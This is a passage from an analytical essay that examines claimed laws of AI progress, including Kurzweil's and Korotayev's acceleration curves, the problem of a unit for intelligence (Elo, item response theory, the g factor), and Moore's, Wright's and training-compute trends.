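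This counts against the exponential, at least if we trust Modis's choice of milestones. The logistic has not done especially well either. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) treated AI as the latest milestone. Modis's 2026 list dates it to 2023, fifteen years later than the exponential predicted and ten years earlier than the logistic did. He also moved the peak of complexity from about 1990 to roughly the present, and expects the next milestone around 2050. His new bell-shaped curve has an R² of 0.980, meaning that it accounts for 98% of the variation in the data.

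### Why almost any list fits

Andrey Korotayev, a Russian researcher who studies long-run history, noticed that Kurzweil had wrongly called his curve exponential. Kurzweil calls the rupture he expects in human history the Singularity, after the mathematical term for a point where a quantity becomes infinite. An exponential has no such point, but the milestones do seem to have one, because gaps that halve each time add up to a finite total. Modis's "exponential" gaps of 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and so on, sum to about 25 years, so infinitely many milestones would have had to arrive by about 2020.

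Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned each gap into a rate of milestones per year and fitted a hyperbola to Modis's list:

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

Korotayev's curve for Modis's list has an R² of 0.9989. He then fitted a curve to a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked without knowing about Modis and shared none of his sources. Only one event, the origin of life, has more or less the same name and date on both lists. Panov's list gave nearly the same curve, with a constant of 1.886, a final date of 2027 and an R² of 0.9991. Von Foerster's population curve ends at about the same time, in late 2026. Korotayev concluded that fairly strict regularities have governed the growth of complexity on Earth for billions of years.

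The fit is much less surprising than it looks, because the two quantities on the chart are related from the start. Each gap is part of the time remaining before the final date, and a constant of about 2 means that each gap uses up about half of that time. The fit is therefore weak evidence of the agreement between independent measures that a law needs. Even a list of events in which each gap took up a random share of the remaining time, anywhere from 20% to 80%, would give an R² above 0.99 if it stretched over ten billion years.

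The fit therefore requires only that people choose events spaced very roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of years before the present. People tend to do this anyway. On Modis's list, the first multicellular life is one entry that stands for hundreds of millions of years, while the transistor and the internet get an entry each. Two authors with the same habit can agree even if they share no sources. The habit also puts the infinite point within the author's lifetime or shortly after it, whenever the author lives.

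Korotayev can fairly reply that von Foerster's curve describes world population, which involves no choice of milestones. Some of the acceleration is surely real as well, since stone tools changed very little over tens of thousands of years. But world population stopped following the hyperbola in the early 1970s, and Korotayev himself reads the date at which his formula reaches infinity as a turning point after which development slows down. Taken literally, his formula implies about one milestone a year at the end of 2026 and two a year by the end of 2027, each comparable to the industrial revolution.

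*Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that the same milestones can fit either the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity. A better list of milestones would not settle which is right, because early data cannot show whether growth will level off.

### Kurzweil's predictions by 2026

Kurzweil's forecasts about machines are easier to check. The forecasts in the table come from his 2001 essay, except those for 2029 and 2045, which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes. He estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

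| Prediction | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches one human brain | 2010 | Two or three years late |
| Computers read and understand text by themselves | The 2010s | Roughly right, perhaps a few years late |
| $1,000 of computing matches one human brain | 2020 to 2023 | Missed by a factor of about 100 |
| AI can do everything any human can do | 2029 | Not yet due |
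| Tiny robots scan the brain from inside its blood vessels | 2030 | Not yet due, and nobody has built one |
| People multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI | 2045 | Not yet due |

The clearest miss is the price of computing. *Halfway to the Singularity*, an essay on Kurzweil's forecasts, compares his prediction for 2023 with his own data and finds a shortfall of two orders of magnitude. His formula predicted the actual 2023 level for about 2016, so computing was about six or seven years behind. Kurzweil had argued in 2001 that even large errors in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity would shift his dates by only a few years. That is true if computing grows as fast as his formula predicts, but when growth is slower, the delay gets longer every year.

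His prediction about reading was much more accurate. By the early 2020s language models could summarise long documents and answer questions about them, and their developers had trained them on a large part of the text available online. Kurzweil had mentioned training large neural networks as one possible route, but the route he found most compelling was to scan a human brain and copy its design. Developers built language models without using brain scans.

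Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 seemed outlandish to many people when he made it, but it no longer does. AI models now outperform most specialists in parts of mathematics and programming. They still fail at plenty of ordinary paid work, and robots remain well behind people at most physical tasks. Kurzweil may be right, or wrong by only a few years, which would be remarkable forecasting.

It would still not confirm his law. In Jordan's terms, a prediction supports a law only if it follows from that law and known conditions. Kurzweil argued that cheap computing would lead to machines with the power of a brain, and then to software copied largely from the brain. Machine intelligence has advanced quickly, although computing is far more expensive than he expected and the software came from elsewhere. He could fairly reply that companies made up the difference by spending more, and that his model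 includes rising spending as N. But in his equations, more spending makes the price of computing fall faster, and the price fell more slowly than his curve required.

Kurzweil's prediction for 2030 is a harder test of the law. He wrote that by then $1,000 of computing would match about a thousand human brains, or 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second. Reaching that from the 2023 level would take a 200,000-fold improvement in seven years.

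## What is supposed to grow: the problem of a unit for intelligence

Kurzweil's prediction about computing in 2030 is easy to check by counting calculations and dollars, but there is no agreed unit of intelligence for checking his prediction that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that even researchers who consider intelligence real and important disagree about what it is. Several recent models of AI speeding up AI research track efficiency instead. Efficiency is how much work an AI system gets out of a given amount of computing, and it has a unit. But Ord points out that such a model describes an efficiency explosion and leaves open what would happen to intelligence.

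### When "twice as much" means something

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) follows the psychologist S. S. Stevens in classifying scales by how far people can change the numbers without changing what they mean. An ordinal scale gives only an order, so a runner-up may be a second or an hour behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal steps are equal amounts, but the zero is a convention, as with calendar years. A ratio scale also has a true zero, as weight and money do.

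| Scale | Everyday example | Harmless changes | Does "twice as much" mean anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Finishing order in a race | Any that keep the order | No |
| Interval | Calendar years, °C | Moving the zero, resizing the unit | Only for differences |
| Ratio | Weight, money, time taken | Resizing the unit | Yes |

The Kelvin scale has a true zero, absolute zero, so temperatures on it can be compared as ratios. Since 10 °C is 283 K and 20 °C is 293 K, a day at 20 °C is about 3.5% hotter than one at 10 °C.

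"Twice as intelligent" only makes sense on a scale where zero means no intelligence, and IQ has no such zero. Testers traditionally rank people and fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, points out that they could just as well have set the average at 0, which would make anyone above it infinitely more intelligent than the average person. The equal steps are also an assumption, since the gap between 85 and 100 matches the gap between 130 and 145 because the testers chose a bell curve.

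Even when a score has a true zero, its ratios may not be ratios of ability. A pupil who gets six marks out of ten has 50% more than one who gets four, but isn't necessarily 50% better at maths. Lewis contrasts this with sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional, because the time is almost a direct measure of speed.

### The same progress on three scales

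Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and each model scores twice as high as the last. The table lists this score as A, beside two others calculated from it. B is the base-2 logarithm of A, which rises by 1 with each doubling, and C is 1 − 1/A.

| Year | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 0.97 |

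Progress is exponential on scale A, linear on B and nearly finished on C, but all three rank the models in the same order. If we know only that order, whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on which scale we choose.

Changing the scale can even make intelligence infinite. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) imagines a chess program whose intelligence, *I*, rises steadily to a maximum of 1, which is perfect play. If intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − *I*) instead, the same program's intelligence becomes infinite when it reaches perfect play. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, because a program at 0.501 is only slightly better than one at 0.500.

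Rescaling does not change the date when machines pass a fixed mark. If the model of year 3 is the first to beat a human expert, it is the first on every scale. But whether progress was speeding up before that date depends on the scale.

### "5000 times more capable"

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) contains a forecast that depends entirely on such a choice of unit. It starts from the length of software task that AI models complete with 80% success, measured by the time a skilled person needs. This length has doubled about every seven months. O'Neill and colleagues infer that AI systems become more than three times as capable each year, and that by 2030 they will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023) and 200 times more capable than GPT-5 (released in 2025).

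The arithmetic is correct, since a factor of 5,000 is a little over 12 doublings, which take about seven years. Task length also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that a model can handle tasks 5,000 times longer. Calling the model 5,000 times more capable assumes that capability is proportional to task length. If each doubling instead adds the same amount of capability, the model of 2030 is about 12 steps above GPT-4 and progress has been linear.

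O'Neill and colleagues also report scores of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5 on a framework that covers ten areas of human cognition. By that measure GPT-5 is about twice as capable as GPT-4, whereas the two forecasts imply that it is 25 times as capable. They fairly warn that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks, but more realistic tasks would not solve the problem of the unit.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete 293-minute tasks half the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, managed 719-minute tasks. Lewis shows that, on the proportional reading, this update would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. Lewis still sees some merit in the proportional reading, since employers pay for labour by the hour and a machine that can do tasks twice as long might be about twice as useful. But usefulness is different from intelligence,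 and economists can measure it more directly.

### Elo ratings

Chess players have one of the better units of skill. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system in which only the difference between two players matters:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the players' ratings, and P(A) is the share of the points A should expect, with a draw counting as half a point. Equal players expect 50% each. A lead of 100 rating points raises A's share to 64%. With a lead of 400, the exponent is −1, so A expects 1/1.1, or 91%. That is equivalent to odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 raises the odds to 100 to 1.

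Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change none of these predictions, so Elo is an interval scale, and a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. But there is a ratio scale behind it. If we define a player's strength S as 10^(R/400), the formula becomes

P(A) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Lewis, who credits Ord with the point, explains that strength has a true zero, a player who always loses, and that doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of winning against any opponent. That doubling adds about 120 Elo points. Chess therefore has two usable units, and steady growth in Elo is exponential growth in strength.

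Both work because being good at chess is almost the same as winning at it, but most tasks aren't contests. If one program beats another in 999 of 1,000 coding competitions, its odds of winning are about a thousand to one, but its code may have been only slightly better each time.

### Item response theory

Most tests of AI models have no opponent, but a question can take the opponent's place. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, treats each answer as a game between the test-taker and the question. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the chance of a correct answer as

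P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. It is 73% for someone whose ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% at two units. Apart from the size of the unit this is the Elo formula, and one unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points.

Nobody knows the models' abilities or the questions' difficulties in advance, so statisticians use a table of which model got which question right to find the values that make those results most likely. They can then compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests well enough. The data don't determine where the scale's zero lies or how large its unit is.

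In the Rasch model, one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on every question, so equal steps have a definite meaning. But real questions differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. Many applications, including the Epoch Capabilities Index for AI models, therefore add a slope a to each question or test and replace b − θ with a(b − θ). The same gain in ability then improves the odds more on some questions or tests than on others.

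Lewis argues that the sizes of the steps come from the S-shaped curve the statisticians assumed. On a test with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves can fit the data equally well and give different steps. Without the assumption that every test has the same shape of curve, only the order of the models remains. Lewis concedes that changing the curve would mostly affect details, such as the gap between two neighbouring models. The bigger worry is that even perfect steps would measure only how well a model answers questions, while its skill at the underlying subject could grow faster or slower.

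One remedy is to tie difficulty to something outside the test, such as the time people need for a task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compared this time with the difficulty of 228 software tasks for AI models. Difficulty rose with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Equal steps on a logarithmic chart of task length are therefore not always equal steps in difficulty. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI model than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

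### A definition that nobody can compute

Elo ratings and item response theory need opponents or questions, and somebody has to choose them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid the choice by including every task that a computer could set. They describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and define it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

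Here π is an agent, which may be a person or a program, and μ is an environment, such as a game, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum Σ runs over every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1.

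Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so reward earned in an environment that takes 10 bits to describe is multiplied by 1/1,024, and in one that takes 20 bits by about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. The weighting can give specialists low scores. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does extremely well at chess, but the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward.

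The score runs from 0 to 1, and 0 means no reward anywhere, so ratios are meaningful. But exponential growth cannot last long on this scale, because an agent that scores 0.1 can double its score only three times.

The scale cannot be used in practice as it stands, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and present their formula as a definition rather than a test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn it into a practical test. Any such test can use only a finite sample of environments, so someone must again decide how to choose them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This matters for the rankings, because with enough weight on chess, Deep Blue would rank above the basic learner.

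### Felten's argument from chess

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could design still better machines, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The computer scientist Ed Felten disputed this in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. His evidence was a chart on which the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for over thirty years. Computing capacity and the performance of the algorithms had both grown exponentially over the same period. If designing machines is like playing chess, Felten argued, then exponential growth in a machine's intelligence leads to only linear growth in how well it designs other machines. In that case

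dI/dt = log I

where I is machine intelligence. The solution grows roughly as T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than a straight line. Between T = 1,000 and T = 2,000 it increases 2.2-fold, when a straight line would double. Felten said that nobody could be sure machine design is like this, but found it very plausible and put the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion.

Some readers objected that linear growth in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that an exponential version of the rating, which he called ExpElo, makes exactly the same predictions. At the 50 points a year he reports, thirty years add 1,500 points to Elo and multiply ExpElo by about 5,600. He preferred Elo because chess officials had chosen it for human players and the US Chess Federation's classes are evenly spaced, 200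 points apart. Elo is therefore convenient for sorting chess players, but we can infer little from it about how much a better machine designer speeds up the next design.

The choice of unit matters because Felten's equation has intelligence on both sides. If we measure chess performance by strength instead of Elo, performance in the same record grows as a power of computing. Applying this relationship to machine design gives Moravec's equation dx/dt = x^p, in which growth can be slow, exponential or infinite depending on p. So we can't use the chess record to judge whether to expect an explosion until somebody shows which unit of chess skill corresponds to progress in research. Measuring how long AI developers take to halve the computing that a fixed task requires would be more direct, since days and calculations both have a true zero.

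Felten also pointed out that nobody can play better than perfectly, which is true whether progress is measured in Elo or in strength. He cited research that put perfect play at a rating of around 3,600, when the best programs were at 3,400 to 3,500, and he expected chess ratings to level off within a few years on either scale. We cannot tell from chess whether research as an activity has a similar ceiling, or how far away it is.

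### When effects outgrow the score

A small gain in skill can have a large effect. Hutter accepts that universal intelligence has a maximum, but suggests that among agents close to it, a tiny lead might decide which one survives or holds power. He compares this to sports in which a split second decides the winner, though he calls the analogy weak. Lewis gives a fuller example from football. Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster than an ordinary professional, but the best players can earn many times more and win far more championships.

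Long tasks also magnify small differences in accuracy per step. A machine that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake about 37% of the time. Improving its accuracy per step to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, raises its success rate on the whole task to about 90%.

Felten's own model of error rates, in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, also produces a sudden effect. Suppose people make errors in 5% of cases and a machine's error rate starts at 20% and halves each year. For two years the machine is no better than people. In the third year its error rate falls to 2.5%, and it provides half the benefit it can ever bring. The gains then shrink, because the error rate cannot fall below zero. Felten admits that doing one task better may make other tasks easier, which would multiply the benefit.

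These replies weaken Felten's case, since linear progress in skill is compatible with rapid change in the world. But they don't establish a law of growing intelligence, because the rapid growth they describe is in earnings, completed tasks or power. Effects can also lag behind skill. Felten observed that people could produce almost unlimited numbers of near-perfect chess programs, and that this would change human life very little.

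### One number for many abilities

All these scales put every system on a single line. Human abilities fit on one fairly well. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores.

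The pattern is even stronger in AI models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis by Ilić and Gignac that found a general factor accounting for 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten tests. Krakauer found 90%, but from only 19 models and five tests.

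Part of this is due to the passage of time. Newer models are better at almost everything, so their scores on any two tests rise together even if the abilities have nothing else in common. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the general factor still accounted for 77%. Shared training data and developers' habit of aiming at the same well-known tests could explain some of what remains.

The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that on four tests it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. Developers began to sell models that reason at length before answering at the start of that later period. The later group contains only four models, which Krakauer concedes is too few to confirm a change. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) proposes a larger set of distinct skills instead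 of a single factor. The two views are compatible, since psychologists also find narrower abilities beneath g.

A strong general factor justifies ranking models along one dimension, but it doesn't supply a unit. Krakauer converts the factor into a score from 0 to 100 by giving 0 to the weakest of the 19 models, a version of Meta's Llama 2, and 100 to the strongest. GPT-4 scores 58, but ratios between scores have no meaning, because including a weaker model would have moved the zero.

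The measured speed of progress also depends on how the abilities are combined. In Krakauer's data, scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year on a test of general knowledge and by 34 on competition mathematics. An average of the two rises by 21.5 points a year if they are weighted equally, but by 11.5 if mathematics gets a tenth of the weight. Lewis notes that there is no correct set of weights for people or machines.

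Measuring temperature once posed similar problems. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so thermometers made with them give slightly different readings, and physicists needed both better instruments and a theory of heat to arrive at the Kelvin scale. Lewis thinks the measurement of AI might follow the same path but sees a harder problem. The differences between thermometers were small, whereas AI progress looks linear on some measures and exponential on others. Early thermometer makers could also check their instruments against freezing and boiling water. AI researchers have few such fixed points, and they keep replacing their tests as models learn to pass them.

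## Moore's law and other laws of improving technology

Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which engineers can count, so it avoids the difficulty of finding a unit for intelligence. It is also one of the longest-lasting regularities in computing, and people who propose a law of growth for AI usually have it in mind.

### What Moore claimed

Moore's law began as a claim about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, explained that putting more components on a circuit spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but also raises the chance of a defect that ruins the whole circuit. At any given time, therefore, the cost per component is lowest at a particular number of components, which in 1965 was about 50. Moore observed that this number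 had roughly doubled every year and saw no reason why it shouldn't keep doubling for at least ten more years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964. His forecast amounts to sixteen doublings from a single transistor in 1959, since 2¹⁶ is 65,536.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, reported that the most complex chips had kept roughly to this schedule. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into three causes:

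20 (larger chips) × 32 (finer lines) × about 100 (cleverer circuits) ≈ 65,000

The cleverness lay largely in wasting less space on wiring and on the gaps that isolate components. Moore expected larger chips and finer lines to keep contributing at the old rate. But the latest memory chips had hardly any waste left to remove, so he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. His 1975 paper attributes the change to the disappearing waste, although Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* says the reason was that he had switched his attention from memory chips to processors.

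Moore identified the conditions behind the trend, asked how long each would last, and lowered the rate before the data required it. This is close to what Popper called a conditional prediction. The revised forecast was very accurate. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) reports that transistor counts doubled about every two years for more than half a century.

### Transistors, speed, price and energy

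People also use "Moore's law" to mean that computers get faster, cheaper or more efficient. Until about 2005 these improvements happened together, thanks to a relationship that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. If engineers shrink transistors and lower their voltage in proportion, each square millimetre of chip holds more transistors but uses the same power. Engineers could therefore add transistors and run them faster without overheating the chip. Zhang (2022) estimates in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* that each generation of chips gained about 40% in performance from a faster clock (the signal that paces a chip's operations) and about 41% from designs that used the extra transistors. Since 1.40 × 1.41 ≈ 2, performance doubled along with density.

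Dennard scaling ended around 2004, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much without transistors leaking current. Clock speeds stalled, and manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip. Extra processors speed up work that can be divided into separate parts, but they help much less when each step depends on the previous one.

The table combines figures from Moore, Our World in Data and Zhang with the price record in Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023). The percentages below are the ordinary equivalents of the logarithmic rates that Coyle and Hampton report.

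| Quantity | Earlier pace | Later pace |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Doubling every year until 1975 | Doubling about every two years |
| Transistors per unit of area | Doubling about every two years | Doubling time of more than three years by 2022 |
| Clock speed | Rising about 40% per generation until 2005 | Almost flat |
| Price of computation on ordinary processors | Falling 36% a year, 2000–2005 | Falling 19% a year, 2005–2015, and 3% a year, 2015–2022 |
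| Energy per computation | Halving about every 1.6 years | Halving about every 2.6 years |

Transistor counts have kept closer to Moore's law than density has, partly because chips have grown. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, has 54 billion transistors, and its B200 of 2024 has 208 billion, almost the fourfold increase in four years that Moore's law requires. But the B200 consists of two joined pieces of silicon, each with less than twice as many transistors as the A100. A new generation of chips no longer comes close to doubling density. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of its 2-nanometre chips in late 2025. It advertised about 15% more density than its 3-nanometre chips, with either 10–15% more speed or 25–30% less power.

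The 3% figure for prices depends heavily on one of the four benchmarks that Coyle and Hampton averaged. Computation on that benchmark became about 15% more expensive each year, and without it prices fell by about 9% a year. AI developers mostly use graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. The price of computation on GPUs fell by 28% a year from 2006 to 2015 and by 17% a year from 2015 to 2022. So price declines have slowed, but less for GPUs.

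Koomey's law, named after the researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes the regular improvement in the energy efficiency of computing. At the original rate, a given amount of electricity can power about 80 times as much computation after ten years, and at the later rate about 14 times as much. Zhang notes that at the original rate, computers would have reached the Landauer limit by around 2050. This limit is the least energy that physics allows for an operation that erases information, as ordinary computing steps do. Koomey doubts that physics restricts progress and thinks the only limit is people's cleverness.

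### Why the doubling lasted

Chipmakers had plenty of room to shrink their circuits before reaching physical limits. In 1975 their finest lines were five micrometres wide, and Moore saw no basic obstacle to reaching one micrometre or less. Each reduction in line width made components cheaper and, until about 2005, faster, so customers bought the new chips, and their purchases funded the next reduction.

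Chipmakers also came to treat the doubling as a schedule. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials and design software from many companies, and a supplier gains little by being ready two years before the others. From the 1990s the industry published joint roadmaps that set out what each part of the process had to achieve, and by when, to maintain the doubling. Zhang mentions the view that Moore's law is a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the Computer History Museum's *2015* credits Moore's projection with driving advances in magnetic storage as well as in chips.

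Keeping to the schedule took more and more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, added up the research spending of about thirty chip and equipment companies and divided it by the average income of a male college graduate. This gives an "effective number of researchers", the number of people the money could have hired. They then defined

research productivity = growth rate of transistor count / effective number of researchers

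"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats the growth rate of transistor counts as constant from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or nearly 7% a year. With the most conservative measure of research spending, it fell by a factor of 8. If Moore's law slowed during those years, the true fall was steeper.

This result depends on counting each doubling as the same amount of progress. A doubling added a couple of thousand transistors to a leading chip in 1971 and billions in 2014, so counting the transistors added would show that researchers have become far more productive. But Bloom and colleagues chose the right measure for testing a law of exponential growth, because such a law is a claim about doublings. The industry sustained that growth only by increasing its research effort exponentially too.

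### Computing before the chip

The economist William Nordhaus extended the record back to 1850 with data on 253 computing devices. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), the unit of computing power is roughly that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply them in 80. The tasks changed from adding up ledgers to simulating particle physics, so Nordhaus linked a series of different tests end to end. He found that the cost of a computation, after inflation, had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion by 2006.

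Nearly all of the improvement came after the early 1940s. In 1909 the Burroughs company boasted that a clerk with its adding machine could do in a minute and a half what took nine minutes by hand. Until the Second World War the best machines were only 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and they improved by about 3% a year. The trend then broke, most probably in 1944. Someone who extended the old trend from that year to 2006 would have predicted roughly a sixfold improvement. Between the 1940s and the early 2000s, the typical machine in Nordhaus's data actually became about 500 million times faster.

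After the break, the cost of computation halved about every 1.9 years until 1980 and every 1.1 years after that. Rapid progress therefore began with relays and vacuum tubes, about twenty years before Moore's article. This supports Kurzweil's view that successive technologies can carry on a single trend. But his smooth curve fits much less well with the jump in the 1940s and a slower stretch in the 1970s, which Nordhaus could not explain. The pace of the 1990s also did not last. In Nordhaus's series, the cost fell 10,000-fold between 1990 and 2010, while in Coyle and Hampton's broadly similar series for processors, it fell only about 100-fold between 2000 and 2022.

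### Wright's law

In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed a rule in which costs depend on experience instead of time. The cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, the total number ever made, doubles:

C(x) = C₁ × x^(−b)

C₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is cumulative output, and b sets the speed of learning. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, that factor is 0.80, so the cost falls by 20%. An aircraft maker whose first plane costs $1 million would build the second for $800,000, the fourth for $640,000, the eighth for about $510,000 and the thousandth for about $110,000.

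*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only a fixed design, which workers learned to build more efficiently with practice and better tools. Later researchers applied his formula to technologies whose designs also change.

A factory with steady output learns more and more slowly on this formula. If it makes 100 planes a year, its total goes from 100 to 200 in one year, but the next doublings take two years, then four, then eight. If production itself grows exponentially, however, cumulative output doubles at regular intervals and cost falls by a constant percentage a year. With cumulative output growing as e^(gt), where g is its growth rate, Wright's formula becomes

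C(t) = C₀ × e^(−bgt)

where C₀ is the cost at the start. This is Moore's law applied to cost.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Moore's and Wright's laws on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, transistors and solar panels. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past year, then compared its forecasts for the following years with what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. A formula combining the two matched the past well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it from the comparison. The two laws performed alike because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

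*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law predicted only slightly better than Moore's law, and that their errors were usually similar in size and direction. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used data on 53 technologies to work out how fast the errors of Moore-type forecasts grow as the forecasts extend further into the future.

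The near-tie leaves open whether costs fall over time whatever people do, as under Moore's law, or only if people keep making more, as under Wright's law. A technology whose production had shrunk for a long time could distinguish the two, but Nagy and colleagues had hardly any examples. Falling costs may also cause production to rise, since people buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper.

### How a law of intelligence would differ

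Moore's law has a unit, which a law of intelligence would lack. It also describes an input, since more transistors let a computer do more but don't determine how much more. Nordhaus found that computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law between 1982 and 2001, and Coyle and Hampton found that processor performance has grown more slowly than Moore's law since the late 1990s.

The link from transistors to research is looser still. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that computing resources doubled about every two years, while the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents doubled every ten. They explain the gap with a standard formula from economics:

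Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is research output, K is the stock of computing, L is the number of researchers, and A covers everything else. The exponents come from the finding that research organisations pay about 80% of the value they produce to their staff. If only computing doubles, output rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so doubling output takes five doublings of computing, or ten years. But this ratio depends on which output is measured. An index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from machine-learning tests doubled every two and a half to three years.

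Finally, Moore's law was partly a plan. Chipmakers could plan a doubling because they knew what it required, such as finer lines and fewer defects. An AI company can also plan to build a larger computer, but it doesn't know what doubling intelligence would require.

### Training compute

The plans of AI developers show up most clearly in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Douglas and Verstyuk cite a study that found that training compute doubled every 18 months between 1952 and 2010 and every 6 months between 2010 and 2022. The earlier rate is close to the rate at which computers improved, so developers could have kept up with it on fairly steady budgets. Over the 12 years after 2010, the new rate multiplied training compute by about 17 million, compared with 256 if the earlier rate had continued.

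Most of the difference came from higher spending. Korinek (2024) gives the arithmetic in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*. A doubling every six months is a 16-fold increase in two years. Moore's law accounts for a factor of 2, so spending must account for the remaining factor of 8, which means nearly tripling every year. Even this may overstate how much the chips improved. If computation on GPUs becomes 17% cheaper each year, as Coyle and Hampton found, a dollar buys only about 1.45 times as much after two years. Spending would then have to grow 11-fold in two years, or 3.3-fold a year. The true growth in spending probably lies between these two estimates, because Coyle and Hampton's measure leaves out the faster, less precise arithmetic that AI chips have increasingly used.

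Korinek estimates that training compute grew about fourfold a year up to 2024. Outsiders are less sure of the rate since then because leading companies now publish little about the compute used for their newest models. By 2024 the largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Korinek calculates that the same trend could lead to trillion-dollar runs by the end of the decade. Chip companies could increase their research effort by 7% a year for decades, but no industry can triple a budget every year for that long.

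### The densing law

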